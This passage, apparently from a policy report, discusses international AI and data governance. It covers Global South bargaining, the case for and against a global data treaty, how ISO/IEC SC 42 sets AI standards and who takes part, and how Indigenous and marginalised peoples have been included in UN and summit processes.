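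*Digital Bandung* (Musavuli, 2025) relies more on governments. Its title refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders from Asia and Africa met to oppose colonial domination. Musavuli, a Congolese analyst, wants countries of the Global South to set shared standards, negotiate with technology companies together, and build regional data centres and cloud services. He cites a subsea cable failure in March 2024, which cut off millions of people in West Africa, and an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025. Both are good arguments for backup infrastructure, but weaker evidence about whether joint bargaining over data would work.

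Musavuli also emphasises Congo's cobalt, which goes into batteries. Minerals are in some ways better for bargaining than data, because a buyer cannot copy them. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price rose sharply. However, most Congolese cobalt goes to refineries in China, so a restriction meant to pressure American AI companies would first hurt Chinese companies. China is one of the BRICS partners Musavuli wants African scientists to work with.

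China is the hardest country to place in any alliance of data suppliers, because it negotiates alongside the G77 and favours UN-centred rules but also hosts large AI companies. Civil society groups told the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Musavuli recommends Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, as a basis for African language tools. This is practical because anyone can run an open model on their own machines, but it is hard to reconcile with Mejias's call for non-alignment with both countries.

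Countries' other interests also diverge. India's outsourcing firms need data from abroad, and Singapore earns money from data passing through it. Malaysia cared more about its tariff rate than about keeping its freedom to restrict data. Musavuli notes that OpenAI has opened an academy at the University of Lagos and that a Ghanaian minister has promoted Google's Gemini app. A government that wants investment from these companies may not want to join a boycott of them.

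Some forms of joint bargaining are still possible despite these differences. The African Group includes oil exporters, tourist islands and some of the poorest countries in the world, and it still got the tax negotiations started and won the vote on how to run them. It had a specific demand, a single forum and a deadline. G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) refers to enhancing the group's "joint negotiating capacity", but the G77 has no comparably specific demand on data. A coalition might begin with one type of data that is hard to replace, such as health records or speech in African languages, and agree on minimum terms for licensing it.

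Musavuli proposes that states recognise data as a national resource under public oversight. Where an Indigenous people claims its own data, this would move control from a foreign company to a government ministry rather than to the people themselves.

### For and against a single law

The main argument for a single global law is that the current patchwork of laws works worst for people with little power. A person whose data has gone abroad may have no regulator to complain to. Separate laws also let companies choose where to operate, which tempts governments to compete by protecting people less. Bovarini and colleagues think that, if people want convergence, international organisations and agreements may be the only realistic route to coherent, enforceable standards. They also expect some fragmentation to continue.

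Besides the differing tolerance for surveillance that Roberts and Montoya cite, variety in national laws has practical advantages. Countries can see which of each other's rules work, and a mistake in one law does not affect everyone. Treaties are slow to correct. In 2025, the 2018 update to Convention 108 still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect, and most of today's AI products did not exist when it was written.

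A second worry is that the common standard would be low. To satisfy nearly two hundred governments, negotiators tend to choose general wording and leave the details to national law. Walker and Oliveira found this in the cybercrime convention, where some safeguards depend heavily on each country's existing law. A data treaty with a broad exception for national security could allow a government that spies on its citizens to call itself compliant.

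Much depends on whether the treaty sets minimum standards (a floor) or maximum ones (a ceiling). With a floor, a strict country could join without weakening its rules, but companies would still face many sets of rules. A ceiling would give companies the uniformity they want by stopping countries from going further. The CPTPP's ban on forced localisation is partly a ceiling. The United States would probably insist on some ceiling in return for joining, given its campaign against the GDPR, and the EU would probably refuse one.

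An early treaty could also make present inequalities harder to change. Civil society groups in the tax talks have asked for "anti-lock in" clauses in both protocols, so that countries would not have to endorse the existing tax system or give up reforming it. A data treaty could include a similar clause for countries that have not yet decided how to govern AI training, or for peoples still working out their own rules.

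A narrower agreement might avoid several of these problems. States could keep their own data laws and promise only to help enforce each other's decisions, subject to agreed safeguards. The Dutch regulator could then ask an American court to collect its fine from Clearview AI. Japan and the EU might accept this fairly easily. The United States would be slower to agree, because foreign regulators currently have more fines to collect from American companies than American regulators do from foreign ones.

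## Who writes technical AI standards, and what keeps others out?

Committees of technical experts write much of the detailed guidance on how to test an AI system or document its training data. Companies already need this guidance, while a treaty on data may take decades. The main international committee on AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC created in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology.

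### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation that develops or uses AI should manage it, through policies, risk assessments, records and regular reviews. SC 42 formed an advisory group on the subject in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved a project plan in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the 51-page standard on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023).

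Each country's standards body, such as ANSI in the United States, can join SC 42 as a participating or observing member. Participating members must vote on every draft put to a ballot. Observing members may comment and attend meetings. The table follows the current rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), but the committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001 under earlier editions.

| Stage | Who takes part | Usual time | What a draft needs to go forward |
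|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least four or five members |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group | Varies | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Members and liaison organisations comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
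| Approval | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |

National bodies, other committees, ISO or IEC management, and outside organisations with the highest liaison status can propose a standard. A company or an Indigenous nation cannot do so itself.

The limit on negative votes can block a draft that has two-thirds support. Suppose 30 participating members vote at enquiry and nobody else does. Twenty votes in favour would meet the two-thirds test, but the ten against, a third of the total, would exceed the limit and the draft would fail. It could survive at most seven votes against.

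But by then the working group has settled most of the wording. Paul Cotton of Canada led the group responsible for 42001. National bodies appoint most of the experts in such groups, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so a Māori engineer appointed by New Zealand's standards body would not be a representative in the sense of article 18 of UNDRIP.

The Directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned. They must try to resolve sustained opposition, but can go ahead if they fail. If they did not consider Indigenous peoples an important part of the interests concerned by a standard on training data, for example, they could record an Indigenous organisation's objection and proceed.

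A national body that votes against a draft must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. An objection such as "This people never agreed to the use of its recordings" might not qualify as technical. Someone would probably have to rewrite it to say that the draft lacks a requirement, such as a field showing who gave permission. Committees must respond to every comment, but only national bodies can appeal against a decision.

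### Four kinds of membership

ITU and the IEEE Standards Association also write AI standards. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for this work.

| Body | Members | Who decides | Way in for an Indigenous nation or community group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | One standards body per country | National bodies | A national committee, or an international organisation with liaison status |
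| ITU | States and paying sector members | States alone, if a standard has policy or regulatory implications | A government's delegation, or paid membership with the state's approval |
| IEEE | Individuals and organisations | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Directly |
| CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | National standards bodies from 34 countries | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | A national committee, or a European organisation with liaison status |

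People usually take part in SC 42 through a national committee, which agrees on one position for the whole country. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) shows that INCITS, an industry-based organisation, runs the US group for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. A tribal government could apply to join, but it would have to persuade the technology companies in the group before the US delegation would present its views.

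An international organisation can apply for liaison status instead. Category A liaisons can attend SC 42's meetings, appoint experts and propose standards. They must be non-profit legal entities with members worldwide or across a broad region. Category C liaisons work in a single working group and cannot lead it. Neither category has a vote.

The Navajo Nation could not easily qualify for either, because even category C organisations must be multinational. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in Alaska, Canada, Greenland and Chukotka, would have a better chance. It would need to show relevant expertise and win approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. ISO or IEC would first consult the standards body in the country where the organisation has its headquarters. If that body objected, ISO and IEC's technical management would decide. An Indigenous organisation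 applying in its own name would therefore still depend partly on a national standards body.

An Indigenous broadcaster or telephone company could join ITU as a sector member and help draft standards. But if a standard has policy or regulatory implications, the responsible group can consider approving it only if 70 per cent of the states that reply to a consultation agree, and any state at the group's meeting can then block approval by objecting. ITU has no membership category for Indigenous peoples, despite article 41 of UNDRIP.

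IEEE is the easiest standards body to enter because individuals can join most working groups without being nominated. To pass, a draft needs ballots from at least 75 per cent of the ballot group and approval from 75 per cent of those voting for or against. An Indigenous Data Working Group used this process to write IEEE 2890-2025, a standard on recording the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. IEEE (2025) published it five years after authorising the project.

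An IEEE standard could become an ISO/IEC one, though not automatically. IEEE is a category A liaison of SC 42, and the 2026 Directives allow such liaisons to propose existing documents for adoption. If two-thirds of the participating members voting supported starting the process, the document would go straight to the enquiry vote. If national bodies then asked for immediate technical changes, the adoption would end, unless IEEE had agreed beforehand to let the document go through normal development. Normal development would let SC 42 rewrite a text that Indigenous experts had written elsewhere.

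### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard for certain aims, including safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If Kenya wrote its own requirements for AI in medical scanners, an exporting country could ask why it had not used the international ones. The agreement covers goods, so it is less clear whether it applies to an online chatbot.

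A WTO committee has set six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to development. Under these principles, bodies of all WTO members should be able to take part. Those members are countries, so SC 42 could meet the principles even if no Indigenous organisation took part.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives standards a more direct role. It imposes general requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn those requirements into specific steps. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A company can use another method, but must then show that the method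 meets the requirements.

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards became one of the Commission's reasons for delaying the law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and others to August 2028. The August 2028 date mainly concerns AI in products with their own safety laws. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI still began in August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks they have only given the EU more time.

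The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are not ready. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying when it may do so and cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would also give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). A faster process might suit a small company, but a community that has to consult its own authorities before responding to a draft could find it harder to keep up.

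ISO/IEC 42001 has also entered the European system. JTC 21 sent it to enquiry in November 2025, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and Slovenia published it as a national standard in May 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, is aimed at the Act's requirements, and JTC 21 sent it to enquiry in October 2025.

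Buyers can give ISO/IEC 42001 force on their own by requiring certification. A health ministry, for example, might accept bids only from certified suppliers. An outside auditor issues the certificate after checking a company's procedures. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024. The certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not approve a particular model. One of the standard's controls is a process for recording the provenance of data. In the earlier example of the Zapotec elder's recording, the American company could satisfy that control without the community's permission by noting that the file came from a German archive.

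### Who takes part

In December 2020, shortly after SC 42 approved the 42001 project, the committee had 31 participating and 16 observing members, by ISO's count. Membership alone is a weak measure of influence, since a country can vote on every draft without ever sending anyone to write one. Leadership posts are a better measure, because convenors run the working groups and project editors maintain the drafts.

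The regional figures below come from counting the convenors listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 in November 2024 and the editors reappointed in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Some people held more than one post.

| Region | Convenor posts | Reappointed editor posts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 11 |
| Asia | 3 | 11 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
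| Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 |

The African convenor, Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, represented an ISO committee on language that shares a working group with SC 42. SC 42 replaced Canada's convenor of the 42001 group with one from Ireland for 2025 to 2027. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, is from the United States, which also runs the committee's secretariat. He has led SC 42 from the start and is due to stay until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

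Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, argue that African states have to adapt to AI rules they had little say in making. They discuss texts such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles, but the absence of African editors in SC 42 fits their argument. That absence does not extend to the Global South as a whole. At its October 2024 meeting, SC 42 agreed to ballot six new projects, and all six proposed editors were Asian: three from India and one each from China, Japan and South Korea. Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia objected to some of these ballots, which went ahead anyway. Brazil abstained on all six.

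African countries do take part in the parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed South Africa and Zimbabwe as participating members at its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, and Tanzania as an observer. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) want such countries to help originate AI agreements instead of signing ones that others have already drafted. In a standards committee, this would mean paying people to edit drafts, as India and China already do.

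In Europe, the main complaint is about corporate influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Some consultants may work for public bodies, and this count doesn't show who wrote which clause, but outsiders have had difficulty checking these details. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

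ISO and IEC let participants reveal less than most parliaments do. They bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on positions other people took. An Indigenous delegate could report privately to the organisation that sent them, but could not tell a public meeting at home which country had opposed a proposal.

### What it costs to take part

Hosts of ISO and IEC meetings are not allowed to charge participants, so most of the expense is travel and time. SC 42 has usually held two plenary meetings a year, and the one at Versailles in October 2024 lasted five days. If each trip cost $3,000, attending six over three years would cost $18,000, before wages and any separate working group meetings. A large company can spread this cost over its products, but a community archive might have to choose between sending someone to meetings and paying them to look after its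 recordings.

Taking part requires a long commitment that is hard to interrupt. SC 42 took four years to get from the advisory group to the publication of 42001. A participating member that misses one important ballot receives a reminder, and ISO or IEC can reduce it to an observer if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks. This rule keeps absent members from slowing the work, but it is harder on a standards body with only a few staff to follow dozens of committees.

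Membership can be expensive too. ITU's standardisation sector has charged sector members 31,800 Swiss francs a year, or 3,975 francs for new members from some low-income countries. The discount depends on the country's income, so a Sámi organisation in Norway would not get it however small its budget. People can usually join an IEEE working group for free, but to vote on the final draft they have to pay for a membership or for each ballot.

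Even reading a standard can cost money. New Zealand's official standards shop lists a single-user PDF of ISO/IEC 42001 at NZ$386 before tax (ISO/IEC, 2023). ITU gives most of its standards away. In 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, its basic AI vocabulary, free. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The ruling does not make every ISO standard free.

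Most of the drafting happens in English. ISO and IEC also use French, but anyone who wants to speak another language at a committee meeting needs the chair's permission and an interpreter. The technical vocabulary is another obstacle. A community leader may know exactly who can authorise the use of a song but not how to write this as a testable requirement, and an engineer who could write the requirement may not know who holds that authority.

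### What has changed

The pandemic partly tested whether travel was the main barrier. All six SC 42 plenaries from April 2020 to October 2022 took place online, a period that covered most of the work on 42001. Yet in late 2024, almost no Africans and no Latin Americans held leadership posts. This suggests that making attendance cheaper is not enough, but the evidence is weak, because online meetings may have brought in more ordinary participants and new experts need years to become editors.

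Under the 2026 Directives, hosts of in-person meetings should offer remote access where they can, and online meetings should avoid the hours between midnight and 5 a.m. in participants' local time. But remote access needs a reliable connection, and Okolo and Raji cite ITU figures showing that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet.

More outside groups now have liaison status with SC 42, which had 19 category A and two category C organisations in November 2024 and 26 and three by mid-2026. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, industry associations, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum. None is an Indigenous organisation. UNESCO can raise Indigenous concerns, but its members are states.

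Public money has helped some of these groups attend. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardisation, and has given grants to individual European experts. ISO sponsors some delegates from developing countries. A similar fund for Indigenous organisations could pay for an expert's time as well as travel, and the peoples concerned could choose who receives the money.

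### The case for expert committees

Defenders of the present system say consensus among experts produces usable standards. Someone who has built a speech recognition system knows which errors a test can detect and what the test would cost. Companies are more likely to adopt a method their own engineers have examined, and a regulator working alone would struggle to write hundreds of pages of technical detail. Large committees are also slow. If every affected group had a veto, a standard might never appear, and companies would write their own rules with even less outside scrutiny.

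This argument is strong for technical questions, such as how two systems should exchange a file or how to measure a model's accuracy. It is weaker for questions such as how much error is acceptable or whose permission a developer needs. An engineer may find that a system misunderstands te reo Māori twice as often as English, but engineering does not settle whether a hospital should use it. SC 42 already works on such questions. In October 2024 it agreed, over objections from Germany and Britain, to ballot a project for a template to document the ethical implications of an AI application.

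In practice, it is hard for legislatures to make the policy choices and leave only the measurements to committees, as defenders of the committees might propose. The AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, so whoever writes the standard has to decide what counts as sufficient. People who know how a community governs its recordings have relevant expertise for that work, even if they have never trained a model.

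## How have Indigenous and marginalised peoples been included in AI and data rule-making?

Governments and UN bodies use the word "inclusion" for anything from a seat in the public gallery to a vote on the final text. It helps to compare their processes by who was invited, at what stage, with what power over the text, and what changed as a result. An organisation that speaks after governments have settled a draft has taken part but has little chance of changing it.

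| Process | Who could take part | When | Who decided | Result for Indigenous peoples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Appointed experts, then anyone | Before and after a first draft | Governments | Passages on languages, culture and the environment |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Anyone | Before and during drafting | Governments | A mention in a promise on digital skills |
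| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Any expert who applied | Recruitment | Secretary-General, then the General Assembly | No reserved seat |
| Geneva Dialogue, 2026 | Governments and outside organisations | Consultations, then the meeting | Two co-chairs, who write a summary | No rules to change |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | The host's guests | Mostly at the event | Governments | Hard to trace |
| Expert Mechanism's data study, 2025 | Indigenous peoples, states and others | Gathering of evidence | Independent experts | Advice to states on data and AI |

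### UNESCO's recommendation and the Global Digital Compact

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a soft-law text, in November 2021. The agency's director-general had appointed 24 experts to write a first draft in 2020, and anyone could comment on it through an online survey, early enough to influence the text. Government negotiators reviewed the text again in 2021 and alone had the final say.

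The recommendation's preamble recalls UNDRIP, and its chapter on culture encourages the use of AI to preserve Indigenous languages. The chapter on the environment calls for involving Indigenous communities throughout the life cycle of AI systems that protect ecosystems. But none of the 11 policy chapters is about Indigenous peoples, while one is about gender, and the recommendation has no procedure for a people to refuse the use of its data. It is hard to tell whether the passages on Indigenous communities came from Indigenous submissions, the appointed experts or a sympathetic government.

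Sweden and Rwanda collected written submissions and held open discussions on the Global Digital Compact in 2023, before it was drafted. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations among governments in 2024, while outside organisations commented on drafts in separate sessions. The finished compact names Indigenous Peoples, along with women, older people, disabled people and refugees, in a promise to tailor digital skills training to their needs, but that passage does not recognise them as having authority over data.

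### The scientific panel, the Geneva Dialogue and the summits

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI. The selection rules called for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between women and men, but did not mention Indigenous peoples. A few months before governments agreed these rules, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) had offered to help UN bodies find experts in AI and Indigenous rights, but the rules gave the Forum no part in the selection. The panel may still have Indigenous members, but nobody asked candidates whether they were Indigenous.

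Outside organisations could speak in online consultations before the Geneva Dialogue of July 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, spoke at one of them. Three days before the meeting it set out five demands with another coalition, in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026):

- an end to "AI extractivism", the taking of labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South for AI;
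- heavier duties for some countries than for others, under the climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities";
- accountability for corporations throughout the data and AI supply chain;
- a framework for data governance that serves global equity;
- investment in publicly owned computing power for the whole world.

The coalitions also complained that the many AI summits have failed to tackle these issues. A government could dispute that claim about results by citing many declarations. The coalitions' complaint about a lack of power is easier to support, because only the two co-chairs controlled the Dialogue's summary.

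At the AI summits, the host government decides whom to invite. Britain's published list of organisations at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights but no organisation that represents an Indigenous people. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. France ran a large public consultation before the Paris summit of February 2025, but governments negotiated the declaration.

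India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the first in the Global South, and admitted much larger crowds than earlier summits had. Inclusion was an official theme, and more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration. Hosting gave a Southern government control of the agenda, but that government has long denied that India has distinct Indigenous peoples. Rajkumar Roat, an Indian member of parliament, rejected this position at the UN in July 2026. He spoke for the Scheduled Tribes, the constitutional category that covers Adivasi communities, and put their population at about 140 million.

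There is little public evidence about whether Adivasi organisations or those of Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, influenced the New Delhi declaration. The drafters could plausibly have ignored them, but nobody has shown that they did.

### What the Permanent Forum asked for

The Permanent Forum advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. Governments nominate eight of the forum's 16 members, and the council's president appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations. This process comes closer than any in the UN's AI bodies to meeting UNDRIP's requirement that Indigenous peoples have representatives "chosen by themselves", though Indigenous organisations do not make the final decision.

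In 2025 the forum recommended that UN bodies working on AI ensure the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous Peoples in their processes. It also called for safeguards and grants to prevent harm from digital technologies, particularly to Indigenous women and children. In July 2026 its chair, Aluki Kotierk, told the Expert Mechanism that the forum had urged states and UN bodies to include a dedicated section on Indigenous Peoples in all frameworks for developing and using AI, one that protects data sovereignty and Indigenous knowledge. This demand is easier to check than "meaningful inclusion", because anyone can see whether a framework has the section, although a government could still fill it with generalities.

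Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) covers a study by Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the forum from the Mbororo people of Chad, and the discussion around it at the forum's 2026 session. Experts there thought AI could help Indigenous peoples detect fires, deforestation and illegal extraction on their lands, but warned that it could also add to environmental damage and infringe on their rights.

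The forum has its own problems with participation. Only its 16 members decide on recommendations, so the hundreds of Indigenous delegates who come to New York can speak and lobby but not vote. At the closing meeting in 2026, members adopted their recommendations on future work and emerging issues from an unedited, English-only text. They had negotiated until that morning, and the secretariat needs 96 hours to edit and translate a document. The rapporteur did not read the text aloud before they adopted it, according to the United Nations transcript.

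The chair blamed the UN's shortage of cash, and a reform programme that followed it, for shorter sessions, a shorter report, fewer staff and less interpretation. In the first week, Indigenous delegates had stood in the stairways because the room was too small. The chair apologised to those who never got to speak. The cuts affect the whole UN, so none of this shows hostility to Indigenous peoples in particular. But this is one of the few UN meetings that many Indigenous delegates can attend.

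### The Expert Mechanism's study and panel

The Expert Mechanism has seven independent members, according to CADE's *UN expert mechanism to discuss Indigenous Peoples’ rights in conflict and AI* (2026). Its 2025 study of the right to data involved Indigenous peoples at an early stage. The main opportunity for this was a seminar planned for 2024, which the UN cancelled for lack of money. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, a regional alliance, held a replacement in Chiang Mai, Thailand, that December, with funding from the Christensen Fund, a private foundation. Presentations from the Chiang Mai seminar appear throughout the study.

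In the chapter on AI, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples called for strict regulations requiring AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. It cited harm that had already happened, such as facial recognition systems in New Zealand supermarkets misidentifying Māori. It also described private conservation projects that collect satellite images and recordings of Indigenous territories, turn them into digital tokens and trade the tokens as financial products without protecting the peoples' rights over the material.

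The experts' 2026 study was about armed conflict, but they held a panel discussion on AI on 14 July, where six invited speakers had seven minutes each. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that Indigenous peoples remain largely underrepresented in the processes that shape AI regulations and standards. Vasily Nemechkin, a legal scholar from Mordovia in Russia, proposed a UN strategy or global plan of action on AI and Indigenous rights that would include a way to file complaints. He suggested UNESCO's recommendation as a starting point.

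Olivier Alais of ITU said that technical standards are a legitimate but underused place for Indigenous participation. ITU's members are considering guidelines for identifying human rights risks when they begin drafting a standard. Alais argued that consent and data sovereignty should be addressed at that stage, before anyone builds the system. But he promised only to encourage participation within ITU's membership rules, which do not allow an Indigenous people to join as a people.

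In the open discussion that followed, speaking times were so short that the chair cut off several delegates, including a Batwa speaker from Burundi and a Tsimane student from Bolivia. Some delegates spent much of their time arguing that their people exist. The Khmers Kampuchea-Krom Federation, which speaks for Khmer people in Vietnam's Mekong Delta, said that Vietnam denies their Indigenous status and that AI trained on official records could repeat the denial as fact. An African organisation asked the experts to press African governments for recognition in national law.

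### How governments replied

Twelve governments and the EU spoke during the panel, according to the United Nations transcript. All were broadly sympathetic, and most supported free, prior and informed consent or Indigenous participation in some form. The United States and China, home to most of the largest AI developers, did not speak.

Mexico's plans were among the most specific. It is drafting a general law on Indigenous rights after a 2024 constitutional reform, and plans to consult 16,728 communities belonging to 69 Indigenous peoples and the Afro-Mexican people. Under the draft, Indigenous peoples could run their own telecommunications and propose and receive training in AI. The consultation will be well timed if it takes place before legislators settle the text. Mexico's delegate did not mention a power for a people to stop others from using its data.

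Canada declared that Indigenous data sovereignty must extend to algorithms and systems as well as data, going further than most governments. But earlier in the same meeting, Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University in Montreal, had pointed out that Canada has no central legal framework for Indigenous data sovereignty. Indigenous and non-profit organisations there have written standards, but these are not strictly binding.

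The Sámi Parliament's representative asked for assurance that Norway's government would include the parliament in the national AI initiative. Norway then praised its cooperation with the parliament. New Zealand talked about the growth of the Māori economy and a Māori-led company with an AI tool for health clinics, but did not mention Māori data sovereignty. A speaker from the University of Auckland did mention it, and Valmaine Toki, the Expert Mechanism's chair, supported Māori models of data governance as an example for others.

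Finland asked how states could best protect Indigenous rights in AI, and the European Union asked how to make Indigenous peoples "genuine partners" in shaping AI frameworks. Part of the answer was already in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP). None of the governments offered Indigenous peoples a vote or a veto over AI legislation.

*AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, by United Nations University researchers Park and Gio Lugo Miole (2026), argues that Indigenous Peoples should have more than partnership: they should have meaningful authority over how others develop and use AI systems that involve their data, languages and knowledge. The July panel's main recommendations go into the Expert Mechanism's annual report to the Human Rights Council, where states can adopt or ignore them.

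### Data centres on Indigenous land

Indigenous delegates talked about land and water at the July panel almost as much as about data. The International Indian Treaty Council asked the experts to study data centres, with a focus on water, and to support Indigenous peoples calling for a moratorium until the dangers to health and land are dealt with. The Society of Native Nations, a US organisation, also wanted a study. Of the governments that spoke, only Cuba raised AI's demand for energy and water.

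Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that a conventional data centre may draw 10 to 25 megawatts, and a large one for AI 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 100,000 households. In 2025 the Anacé people of north-eastern Brazil asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data centre, which they say is on their land. Their leaders complained that the developers had violated their right to consultation and dismissed their concerns about water. TikTok did not respond to the reporters, and the case has made no progress, so the alleged failure to consult remains unconfirmed.

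Some Indigenous nations have made their own rules rather than wait for the UN. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums on data centres. Tribal governments in the United States can make laws for their own territory, so their moratoriums can stop a project there, unlike a recommendation from the Permanent Forum. They have much less effect on a data centre outside the territory that uses the same river upstream.

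Other nations want to build data centres. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation has announced a 650-megawatt data centre at an idle power plant and holds 51 per cent of the project. Also in Alberta, the International Indian Treaty Council objects to a Meta project near Edmonton that it says lacks the consent of the treaty nations affected. Unlike a general ban or a general permission, a rule requiring consent could allow the Woodland Cree project and still address the objections near Edmonton, provided that each nation has the information to decide. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, has written guidance for tribal leaders on what to consider before signing an agreement with a data centre company.

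### Workers, disabled people, women and other groups

Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and remove violent material so that companies can train and run AI systems. In May 2023 more than 150 of them met in Nairobi and voted to form an African union of content moderators. The UN's scientific panel and Geneva Dialogue reserve no seats for data workers. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, offers them a better route because workers' delegates vote there alongside governments and employers. Its conference decided in June 2025 that new standards for platform work should include a binding convention. But national union federations usually choose the workers' delegates, and many data workers do not belong to one.

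Women's organisations have had visible results. Besides UNESCO's chapter on gender, the Global Digital Compact makes gender equality one of its principles and commits governments to counter violence against women that uses technology, and feminist groups had campaigned for such language. But these gains may not help Indigenous women with a collective claim. The Kimberley Aboriginal Women's Council from Australia told the July panel that AI systems were copying sacred symbols and artistic styles without respect for cultural protocols, a problem that a clause on online violence would not address.

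People of African descent have had their own permanent forum at the UN since 2021. The forum, which also can only advise, devoted its April 2025 session to reparatory justice in the age of AI. The clearest example for caste-oppressed communities is Ashwini K.P., a Dalit scholar from India and the UN's special rapporteur on racism, who reported to the Human Rights Council on AI and racial discrimination in 2024. The council appointed her as an independent expert, so her report brought knowledge of caste into the debate without giving Dalit organisations a role in writing rules.

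The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left accessibility for disabled people to voluntary codes of conduct. The European Disability Forum, a federation of disabled people's organisations, campaigned for a legal requirement. The European Parliament took up the idea, and article 16 of the final act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules. Others also wanted the change, so the forum cannot claim all the credit. But it had a specific demand while legislators could still amend the text, and it could lobby an elected parliament with power over the outcome.

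### The paradox of participation

Marie-Therese Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) describes a "paradox of participation" in AI governance. People from the Global South can have formal places in a process while others decide how to spend the money and which problems come first. Their presence may then make the result look more legitimate without changing it much. Adding seats on the same terms does little to fix this, though an invitation is at least a start for groups that have been left out.

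Arista described a similar pattern in language technology, where computer scientists and linguists lead many projects to revive Indigenous languages with AI, and few fluent speakers or holders of traditional knowledge shape the work. The people who supply the funds or the technical skill make the decisions. She also reported little agreement, even within Indigenous projects, on what data sovereignty means or how to put it into practice.

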